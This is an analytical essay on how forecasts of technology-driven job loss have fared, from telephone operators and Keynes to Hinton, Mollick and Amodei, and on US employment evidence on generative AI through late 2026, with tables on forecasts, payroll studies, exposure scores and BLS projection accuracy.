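Hinton overestimated how much of a radiologist's job software would take over in ten years. He had good reason to expect rapid progress in image recognition, but hospitals needed software that worked on unfamiliar scanners and that regulators, public insurers and malpractice insurers would accept. Rising demand for scans increased the need for radiologists, but so little of their work was automated that their jobs would probably have been safe even without that demand.

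Mollick's larger mistake was underestimating how much work there would be. Robots did arrive in large numbers, at least at Amazon, but online shopping created more picking and packing than they removed. He also seems to have expected other warehouses to adopt robots faster than they did. Demand matters much more here than in radiology, because without the growth of online shopping, even a modest number of robots might have reduced employment.

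The additional jobs were for radiologists and for people who store, pick and pack goods. These occupations were all familiar in 2016, so neither man's mistake was failing to imagine a new one.

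## Forecasts about generative AI and the job figures through 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted a new round of job forecasts, most of them with deadlines between 2027 and 2035. Unlike Hinton's and Mollick's predictions, most are too recent to judge. US figures up to November 2026 show no general loss of jobs, but they do show employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

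### Six forecasts and their deadlines

The table below lists six forecasts made since 2022. The World Economic Forum's forecast comes from a survey of large employers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports both parts of the forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Fairlie and Wu (2026) quote the warning from Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. The official US projections are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The forecast by the consultancy McKinsey is from *Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026).

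| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide | None |
| World Economic Forum | 2023 | 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created at the employers it covers worldwide | 2027 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 |
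| Fink | 2026 | New graduates could have their highest unemployment rate in years | Summer 2026 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | US employment grows by 5.9 million, or 3.5% | 2035 |
| McKinsey | September 2026 | About 11 million US workers may have to change occupation, while total demand for labour grows | 2035 |

Only Fink's deadline has passed. The World Economic Forum's is next, at the end of 2027, but its figures cover every cause of job change, so even a correct total would be little evidence of AI's effect. In its following survey, published in January 2025, the Forum forecast that 92 million jobs would be lost and 170 million created by 2030. In less than two years, its forecast went from a net loss of 14 million jobs to a net gain of 78 million. The surveys cover different periods and different numbers of jobs, but such a large change suggests that employers' expectations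 are a weak guide.

Goldman's figure of 300 million jobs measures exposure, so employment data could not disprove it. The bank's later estimate that 15 million American workers will be displaced by the mid-2030s is a forecast of gross job loss.

Amodei's forecast is by far the most severe of the six, though he said only that AI "could" do this. The unemployment part is easier to check than the part about entry-level office jobs, because official statistics have no category for those jobs. With today's labour force, an unemployment rate of 10 to 20 percent would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. Amodei knows more than most people about what AI companies are building, but he benefits if people believe AI is powerful.

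In McKinsey's forecast, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that by 2035 automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. The 36 million is the sum of pieces of work from many jobs, not a count of people, and most of the workers affected would stay in their occupations and do different tasks. Eleven million workers, about 7 percent of employees, may have to change occupations. That estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology and how that affects demand for workers.

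The report also allows for AI creating jobs that nobody can yet imagine, so the usual criticism that job-loss forecasts leave out new occupations does not apply to it. It still forecasts a difficult transition. More than 70 percent of shrinking employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, while about 60 percent of growing employment is in the top two-fifths. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining. Almost half would face a large skills gap, take a pay cut or need new credentials. The report acknowledges that these results come from a model, and McKinsey sells advice on the changes it forecasts.

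The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, about a third as fast as in the previous decade. It projects that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 4 percent and sales jobs by 1.4 percent, while computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent and healthcare support by 13.3 percent. The Bureau also expects demand for AI systems and related consulting to help add 927,000 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services.

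Neither forecast is compatible with Amodei's unless employment collapses before 2030 and then fully recovers. The Bureau has recently underestimated job growth. By 2025 the country already had more jobs than the Bureau had projected for 2032.

### Employment in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, whose work is most exposed to language models, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

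Unemployment fell even though the number of people in work, 163.6 million, was about 120,000 lower than a year before. It fell because the labour force, the people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by a million. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. If that share had not changed and the same number of people had been in work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5 percent.

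AI may have had little to do with the fall. Nearly all of it had happened by January 2026. The Bureau brings in new population estimates each January without revising earlier months, so part of the fall may come from the new estimates. The population is also ageing, and more people retire each year.

Employers reported adding an average of only 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October. Payrolls then shrank by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

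There is no wave of layoffs. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reports that fewer than 200,000 people a week were filing new claims for unemployment benefits in September, which is very low. The number of job advertisements on the website Indeed was also slightly higher than a year earlier, after almost four years of decline.

In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) sees the job figures as evidence against the idea that AI destroys jobs. He points out that the share of prime-age Americans in work is close to its record, and that software developers' share of employment has been rising even though AI now writes much of their code. He also argues that good news elsewhere is unlikely to be hiding losses from AI, because most other recent shocks, such as tariffs and the war with Iran, were bad for employment. He suggests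 that AI itself is the recent shock most likely to have helped employment.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. These figures come from a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). By the report's definition, the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to dismissals.

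The 1.5 million is an upper limit on AI's effect by this measure. The researchers note that technology and finance companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and that higher interest rates slowed hiring from 2022. They also assume in their trend line that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace, even though growth in the workforce as a whole was slowing.

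### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

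Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10 percent. For every 100 jobs this age group held in the exposed occupations at the start, it held 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 it would have held if employment there had grown as fast as in the other occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment at all ages in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 percent.

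Reports of this study often compare its 19 percent figure with earlier estimates that were calculated differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative decline at 16 percent in November 2025, and at 13 percent in an earlier version. Both estimates were adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales, but the 19 percent figure was not. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

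Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as in other occupations. The researchers also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mainly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell where people commonly handed tasks over, but did not fall similarly where AI was mainly an aid. Older workers in occupations where AI was mainly an aid did slightly better than average.

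According to Fortune (2026), critics responded to the original study immediately. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms, remote work or the pandemic's after-effects. The August 2026 revision tests several of these explanations. For firms with records going back to 2018, the table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The margins of error are about two standard errors.

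| Researchers allowed for | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±11 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. Leaving out technology firms and computing occupations doesn't remove the gap either. But controlling for education halves it, and what remains could be due to chance.

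The study's most serious weakness is that the most exposed occupations are mostly graduate jobs, which would have declined without AI if employers wanted fewer young graduates for some other reason. Adjusting for education doesn't easily resolve this, because if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI is the cause.

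There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although they were roughly back to where they had been before it by November 2022. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

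A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, where Brynjolfsson also works, cites other studies that show weaker hiring of young people into exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Revelio Labs, a data company, repeated the design with online career profiles. Esposito and Zhang report that the gap it found for the youngest workers had reached 20 percent by August 2026. Revelio also found a 7 percent gap for workers of all ages, which the ADP data do not show.

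Fairlie and Wu looked for the same problem in unemployment and did not find it. They used the monthly government survey of households to compare recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with those of earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. Fink's warning seems to have been wrong, at least for that summer.

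Both results can be true. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer may now work in a shop or a hospital, and will count as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss among 22- to 25-year-olds, whose total employment fell by about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

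Automatic telephone switching did most harm to operators already in the job. If AI is causing the current job losses, it is instead affecting people looking for their first job, while experienced workers have so far kept theirs. Young people can change their plans more easily, but they may miss the early experience that leads to senior work.

### Pay, hours and reported job losses

Employers could also respond to AI by cutting hours or holding down pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) examined official Danish records of workers in occupations where AI chatbots were in use. Two years after adoption, they found almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Esposito and Zhang note that the estimates are precise enough to rule out changes larger than 2 percent.

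The study is strong evidence about the first chatbots, but it came out in 2025, before AI systems could complete long pieces of work by themselves. It also deals mainly with people who had jobs, while the American losses are among people employers didn't hire.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found an effect on pay. They matched 321 occupations to Anthropic's data on how people use its models, and compared pay and employment from 2015 to 2025, before and after ChatGPT's release. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if people were using AI for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. About 5.8 million Americans work in these occupations. After 2023 their real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less than that of other workers, with the largest shortfall among the lowest paid.

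The study concludes that firms are holding down wages instead of cutting staff, but its employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out staff cuts. The estimate is a fall of about 6 percent, with a range from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent, which includes a substantial loss of jobs.

The pay result is also open to doubt. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, and pay growth would probably have slowed even without AI. Edlich and Slok accept that the recovery from the pandemic may have affected their results. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey, which combines three years of responses and so blurs year-to-year changes. The most striking figure, a 24.3-point shortfall for service workers, is based on very few occupations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it.

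In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. The decline in hiring can't explain the difference, because an occupation with fewer junior staff should have higher average pay, not lower. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is one of the critics who attribute young workers' problems to a generally slow job market. For now, the evidence that AI has reduced pay is weaker than the evidence that it has reduced hiring.

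Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data. About 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion.

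Most of those who said they had gained a job from AI must have had a looser idea of a new job than the question intended. Read literally, the answers would mean that 6 percent of American workers had gained a job from AI, twice as many as had lost one. That is nearly 10 million people, many times more than CSET's count of American AI developers or LinkedIn's count of new AI jobs worldwide.

The survey's figure for job losses may also be too high. Three percent would be about 5 million people, more than the 3.3 million displaced workers the government counted from all causes, though that count covers only long-held jobs. Workers often don't know why an employer let them go, and rejected applicants are even less likely to know whether AI was the reason. The survey is better evidence of what workers believe than of how many jobs AI has created or eliminated.

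### Why slow adoption can look like no effect

If AI were reducing the total amount of paid work, we might expect to see it in the payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang built a model of the economy to estimate how large the effect would be. In the model, AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer hours of paid work and makes it easier to launch new products.

Suppose a software company uses AI to answer customers' questions in half the time. It immediately needs half as many hours from its support staff. It will need more hours again only if it wins more customers, and other firms will hire those staff only when they have new products to support. Both take time, so paid work falls before it recovers.

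The size of the fall depends on how quickly AI spreads. In both rows of the table, computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project takes 25 percent less of the founder's effort.

| Efficiency gain arrives | Largest fall in hours worked | When the fall is largest | Hours recover after | Change after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | Immediately | 3 years | +0.3% |
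| Over about seven years | 0.23% | 3.8 years | 6.8 years | +0.3% |

A productivity gain leads to the same final result whether it arrives slowly or quickly. When it arrives slowly, some firms expand and new products appear while other firms are still cutting hours, so the losses and gains largely cancel out each year.

A fall of 4.6 percent would be equivalent to about 7.5 million jobs and would be obvious. A fall of 0.23 percent is equivalent to about 380,000 jobs, or roughly 8,000 a month over 3.8 years. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs in a routine revision. A decline of 8,000 a month would be too small to detect among such revisions, so payrolls would look much the same whether AI was slowly reducing paid work or having no effect.

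Esposito and Zhang also looked for an effect in 72 industries, using official data. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that had existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of the 2019 total, no faster than in the previous three years, and new workplaces added more jobs than were lost. The loss at existing workplaces was 1.1 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, but the standard error was 1.9, so there may be no difference. New workplaces did not add more jobs in exposed industries than in others, although other studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find that AI has increased the number of new firms by 10 to 20 percent in the industries best suited to it.

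The data therefore rule out a sudden change of the size in the model, but not a slow one. Steady payrolls cannot prove either the claim that AI destroys no jobs or the claim that it is causing hidden losses.

The model is also a weaker guide to the future than the table suggests. The large, sudden fall in hours depends on the assumption that firms take years to expand their sales. If they could expand at once, hours would fall by only 0.07 percent. The eventual recovery depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they choose more leisure than the main version assumes, hours are still about half a percent lower after 15 years. The model also includes only one improvement in efficiency, whereas AI keeps improving, and repeated improvements could lead to new cuts before firms had recovered from the last ones.

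Because job totals cannot settle the question, the researchers suggest looking at the hiring of new workers for jobs exposed to AI, where an effect should appear first. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found such an effect there. It fits the slow version of the model, but a general fall in demand for young graduates would produce the same pattern.

### How the forecasts are doing

Amodei's forecast is behind schedule. By November 2026, eighteen months of its five years had passed, and unemployment was lower than a year earlier. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, it would have to rise by 6 points in three and a half years. Unemployment last rose that much over a few years during the financial crisis, from under 5 percent in 2007 to 10 percent in 2009. Such a rise is possible, but a gradual decline in hiring like the present one would not produce it.

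His prediction about entry-level jobs is less clearly off track. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the gap for young workers in exposed occupations was growing by roughly half a percentage point a month. At that rate it would reach about 42 percent by May 2030. But the gap is measured against other occupations that are growing, and the number of young people in exposed jobs has fallen by only 11 percent in three and a half years. The decline would have to become several times faster for half of those jobs to disappear by 2030. It could speed up if AI improves, or reverse if the job market strengthens.

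Goldman's estimate of 15 million displaced workers is still untested, and losses on that scale would be hard to distinguish from ordinary job turnover. The bank forecast displaced workers, but the losses so far seem to be mostly jobs that employers did not fill. Counts of layoffs and displaced workers leave out graduates whom nobody hired. If AI continues to reduce employment mainly through hiring, Goldman's forecast could look far too high in those counts even if 15 million fewer people had jobs than would have without AI.

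The World Economic Forum's forecast is also untested, and American figures could not settle it because it covers employers worldwide. The periods covered by the two forecasts for 2035 have barely begun. The Bureau's forecast implies growth of about 590,000 jobs a year, and payrolls grew by about 800,000 in the year to October 2026. McKinsey and the Bureau expect similar growth in total employment but disagree about where jobs will be lost. McKinsey lists transport and logistics among the main areas of decline, while the Bureau projects 4.3 percent growth in transport and material-moving jobs. Employment in those occupations could show well before 2035 which forecast is closer.

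## Why forecasts of job loss overshoot, and when they fall short

Most of the best-known forecasts of job loss were too high or gave no date by which anyone could check them. The reasons vary, and the growth of unforeseen occupations is rarely the main one. The US government's routine projections, by contrast, have missed most of the declines in individual occupations.

### Ten forecasts compared

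The table lists seven forecasts from the earlier cases and three others. One is from John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Another is from a memorandum about automation that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American activists, writers and academics, sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. The third is from Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* (1995), as summarised by Econlib, an economics website.

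| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T engineers, 1917 | Large cities need 70–80% fewer telephone operators | None | Nearly half of operators' jobs went in smaller cities | Roughly right |
| Keynes, 1930 | A 15-hour working week | About 2030 | Full-time work is still around 40 hours | People wanted more goods, not just more leisure |
| Speakers in Congress, 1940 | Fully mechanised telephone service | A few years | Happened in 1978 | Slow adoption |
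| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Private firms create few new jobs | "Coming years" | US employment rose from 69 million to 164 million by 2026 | Growth in demand |
| Banking experts, 1973 | Cash machines replace up to 75% of tellers | None reported | More tellers in 2010 than in 1980, then a 38% fall by 2025 | One task taken for the whole job |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Machines eliminate up to two-thirds of existing jobs | "Eventually" | Impossible to score | No deadline |
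| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Perhaps 2023–2033 | Employment figures cannot test it | Readers took technical possibility for a forecast |
| Hinton, 2016 | Software outperforms radiologists, so training should stop | 2021 or 2026 | About 10% more radiologists | One task taken for the whole job |
| Mollick, 2016 | Warehouse jobs fall to 450,000 | 2026 | 1.84 million jobs | Growth in demand |
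| Fink, 2026 | New graduates have their highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No jump | Unclear |

Only Mollick gave both a number of jobs and a date, and his forecast clearly overshot. The committee's and Fink's forecasts also failed, though both were hedged. The rest don't predict job numbers, have no deadline, or were roughly right. This is weak evidence that forecasts of job loss always fail.

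Keynes, whom critics often cite as a failed prophet of unemployment, called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the richest countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030, and thought people would then share out the little work that remained. Incomes have risen roughly as he expected, but Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his forecast of leisure "far off the mark". One possible reason, which Keynes himself had raised, is that people may never satisfy their desire to be better off than their neighbours.

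The Triple Revolution committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Its evidence was that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The committee reasoned that private job creation would nearly stop if automation spread to services. But those years included two recessions, so the committee probably mistook weak demand for the effect of machines.

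More cautious advice was available at the time. Johnson (1964) proposed a national commission on automation in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, two weeks before the committee wrote to him. The commission reported in 1966 that it did not expect mass unemployment, and it blamed recent joblessness mainly on slow growth in demand. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent for the rest of the decade, although Vietnam War spending helped.

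### Exposure scores and what they measure

Newer scores of jobs' exposure to AI invite the same misreading as Frey and Osborne's estimate.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the most widely used set. Most of them worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They took about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 sorted the work into three classes:

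- **Not exposed:** the model would not halve the time.
- **Directly exposed:** a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- **Exposed with extra software:** the time would halve only if someone built further software around the model.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with core tasks counting double. The score depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. Suppose two of an occupation's ten equally important tasks are directly exposed and four need extra software. The table shows the occupation's score under three weights, and what each weight implies for the US workforce.

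| Weight on tasks needing extra software | Score of the example occupation | US workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% |
| Half | 40% | 19% |
| Full | 60% | 49% |

A journalist could therefore use the same ratings to report that AI threatens either 3 percent or 49 percent of workers. Neither figure would be a forecast of job loss, because Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how soon employers would adopt the technology, and their ratings do not distinguish software that replaces a worker from software that helps her.

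The ratings are also uncertain. The human raters and GPT-4 put work in the same class only about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again with seven newer AI models. The largest disagreement with the 2023 scores was over how much weight to give tasks that need extra software, which they call "a choice that no data can settle". Their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when those tasks get half weight, and more when they get none.

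The researchers adjusted that index using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and found appreciable use for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match. This figure is a poor measure of what AI can do, because people may use other products for the same work, but it shows how much a score based on use can differ from one based on capability.

Slok (2026), in *AI Exposure*, compared five scores of how exposed jobs are to AI and found that those based on what AI could do run higher than those based on what people use it for. In a follow-up, Slok (2026) reported that the five scores are similar for hairdressers and dancers but vary widely for tax preparers, telemarketers and mathematicians. He thinks this is because the latter jobs mix tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. It may also be partly because scores near zero have little room to differ. Either way, the scores are least reliable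 for the jobs people most often describe as threatened.

Scores for exposure to robots rank jobs quite differently from scores for exposure to language models. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compares three robot scores and finds correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But its own robot score correlates negatively with scores for language models. A warehouse worker may be highly exposed to robots and barely exposed to chatbots, so forecasters need to specify which machines they mean by "AI".

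### Partial automation and slow adoption

Machines rarely take over every task in a job, but Hinton judged radiologists by one task, reading scans, and the experts of 1973 seem to have judged tellers by their handling of cash. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Some, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, and telegraph operators disappeared because their technology became obsolete. Only elevator operators disappeared mainly because machines took over their work.

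This is good evidence against forecasts that an occupation will vanish, but weak evidence that its workers will keep their jobs, because an occupation can lose most of its jobs and still exist. Typists, telephone operators and bank tellers all remain in the official statistics.

A forecast that fails because adoption is slow, like the one about telephones in 1940, may still come true later. The 1973 forecast about tellers also looked less wrong by 2025 than in 2010.

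### How demand changes employment

When machines let each worker produce more, employment depends on how much more people buy. Bessen's model gives a simple formula if we assume buyers' sensitivity to price stays constant.

Suppose a weaving industry employs *L* workers. We measure cloth in units of what one worker originally made in a year, so output per worker, *A*, starts at 1. The industry's output is *A* × *L*. If competition makes firms pass on all their savings, the price of a unit is the wage divided by output per worker, *w*/*A*. With a price elasticity of demand of *e*, buyers purchase:

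quantity = *k* × (*w*/*A*)^(−*e*)

Here *k* stands for everything else that affects sales, such as population and fashion. Setting this equal to output and dividing by *A* gives the number of workers:

*L* = *k* × *w*^(−*e*) × *A*^(*e* − 1)

If *k* and the wage stay the same, raising output per worker by a factor of *A* multiplies employment by *A*^(*e* − 1). The next table shows what happens when output per worker doubles and the price halves.

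| Price elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | +100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | +41% |
| 1 | Twice as much | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | −29% |
| 0 | No change | −50% |

Faster progress creates more jobs in an industry if the elasticity of demand is above 1, and removes more if it is below 1. A forecaster who assumes that doubling output per worker will halve employment is assuming that buyers will buy no more when prices fall.

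The formula assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to buyers. If firms keep half of it as profit, the price falls by 25 percent instead of 50. With an elasticity of 1.5, they then sell 1.54 times as much and need 23 percent fewer workers, even though demand is elastic. The formula also assumes that people are still needed to make each unit. If machines do all the work, extra sales create no jobs in production.

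It also leaves out changes in *k*, such as the move to online shopping that upset Mollick's forecast. That move would have raised demand for warehouse labour even if robots had not made storage cheaper.

Bessen estimated the elasticity at the beginning and end of long records for three American industries. He calls the estimates "very rough".

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
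| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth. The industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen argues that demand grew so much because most people could afford little cloth at first. As it became cheaper they bought more clothes, then curtains, until they had most of what they wanted. After that, lower prices added few sales, and further gains in output per worker cut jobs.

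His model closely matches employment in all three industries over long periods. But it covers only those three, all in manufacturing, and a curve fitted to past sales cannot predict when buyers of another product will stop wanting more.

### US manufacturing since 1979

American manufacturing as a whole followed a similar path. Its employment fell 35 percent, from a peak of 19.5 million in July 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026. GlobeSt reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times contrasts this with software and professional services, where demand grew faster than productivity and employment rose.

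Bessen reports even larger falls in the number of production workers in two industries. Broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. A 1950s forecast that machines would remove most of these jobs would have seemed wrong for years before it came true.

Trade also removed many clothing jobs. Americans kept buying clothes, but more of them were made abroad. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, found that the number of garment sewing machine operators fell by 52 percent over those twelve years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, where they worked, had expected a fall of 14 percent. It had expected companies to move production to lower-wage countries, but the industry shrank much faster than the Bureau had projected.

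Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, but the study he cites dates from 1999, before the surge in Chinese imports. Employment also fell below his model's estimates in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, a shortfall he attributes to globalisation. Manufacturing is still a sound example of demand failing to keep up with productivity, but the loss of nearly 7 million jobs cannot all be attributed to machines.

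### New work and the growth of old work

Bessen agrees with the usual criticism that past predictions "reliably failed to anticipate major new applications of technology". This failure matters most over long periods, because much of the employment growth after the 1964 Triple Revolution memorandum came in work that was rare or unknown at the time. It matters less over ten years, as the predictions by Hinton and Mollick showed.

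Econlib's reply to Rifkin shows how easily people mistake growth in existing occupations for new ones. It lists software developers, programmers and other computing occupations, which together employ nearly 4.8 million people, among job categories that did not exist in 1990. But Alpert and Auyer's figures show 519,000 computer programmers and 403,000 systems analysts already at work in 1988. The Bureau listed both occupations and expected both to grow by about half, which was close to what happened. It still had difficulty predicting how large the known field of computing would become, and underestimated employment there in 2000 by about a million.

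### The Bureau's record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly projects employment in hundreds of occupations and later checks how accurate its projections were. Its record is a better test of forecasting than a list of famous predictions, because it includes occupations that nobody was worried about.

The Bureau projected that total employment would grow by 15.3 percent from 1988 to 2000, but it grew by 21.7 percent. Alpert and Auyer examined the projections for 338 occupations. The Bureau had projected a decline in only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank, so it missed 70 percent of the declines. It had also projected a decline in 30 of the 232 that grew, so only about half of its forecasts of decline were right.

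| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change to 2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand packers and packagers | 635,000 | −12% | +60% |
| Cashiers | 2,310,000 | +13% | +42% |
| Electrical and electronic assemblers | 237,000 | −44% | +4% |
| Bank tellers | 522,000 | +5% | +6% |
| Directory assistance operators | 33,000 | −21% | −20% |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 2,903,000 | +13% | −2% |
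| Word processors and typists | 985,000 | −6% | −51% |
| Travel agents | 142,000 | +54% | −6% |
| Service station attendants | 308,000 | +7% | −55% |
| Typesetting machine operators | 39,000 | +14% | −66% |

The Bureau overestimated some effects of automation on jobs and underestimated others. It expected bar-code readers to slow the hiring of cashiers and machines to replace packers, but both effects were smaller than it projected. It also expected office software to slow the growth of secretarial and typing jobs, but these jobs declined, and its projection was more than a million too high. Service station attendants lost their jobs largely because drivers began pumping their own fuel, which didn't require a machine that could do an attendant's whole job.

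Alpert and Auyer traced just over half of the errors mainly to staffing patterns, the mix of occupations within each industry, and about a fifth mainly to mistakes about how fast whole industries would grow. They describe the projections as conservative, since the Bureau tended to expect less growth or decline than occurred. Earlier evaluations had found the same.

In *The quality of BLS projections*, Rosenthal (1999) reviewed fifty years of the Bureau's projections, which he then directed. He found that they had predicted broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate. Stekler and Thomas (2005), who were outside economists, found in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* that in most cases the projections were about as accurate as extending past trends.

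More recent results are slightly better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now compares its projections with a naive method that assumes every occupation keeps its existing share of employment. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the errors in detailed occupations' shares added up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the naive method. In the evaluation for 2012 to 2022, the figures were 17.1 and 17.8. Professional forecasters with excellent data therefore did only 4 to 7 percent better than the naive method.

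The Bureau also continued to underestimate total employment growth and the number of occupational groups that would shrink. It projected growth of 6.5 percent from 2014 to 2024, about half the actual 12.9 percent. It expected 2 of 22 broad occupational groups to shrink, but 4 did. Forecasts can thus underestimate total employment while missing declines in particular occupations.

### Which forecasts people remember

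The ten forecasts at the start of this section aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often forecasts overshoot. Alarming predictions become famous, and critics repeat the ones that failed. Few people quote the 1966 commission, which was broadly right, or the Bureau's projection for directory assistance operators, which was within half a percentage point of the actual change.

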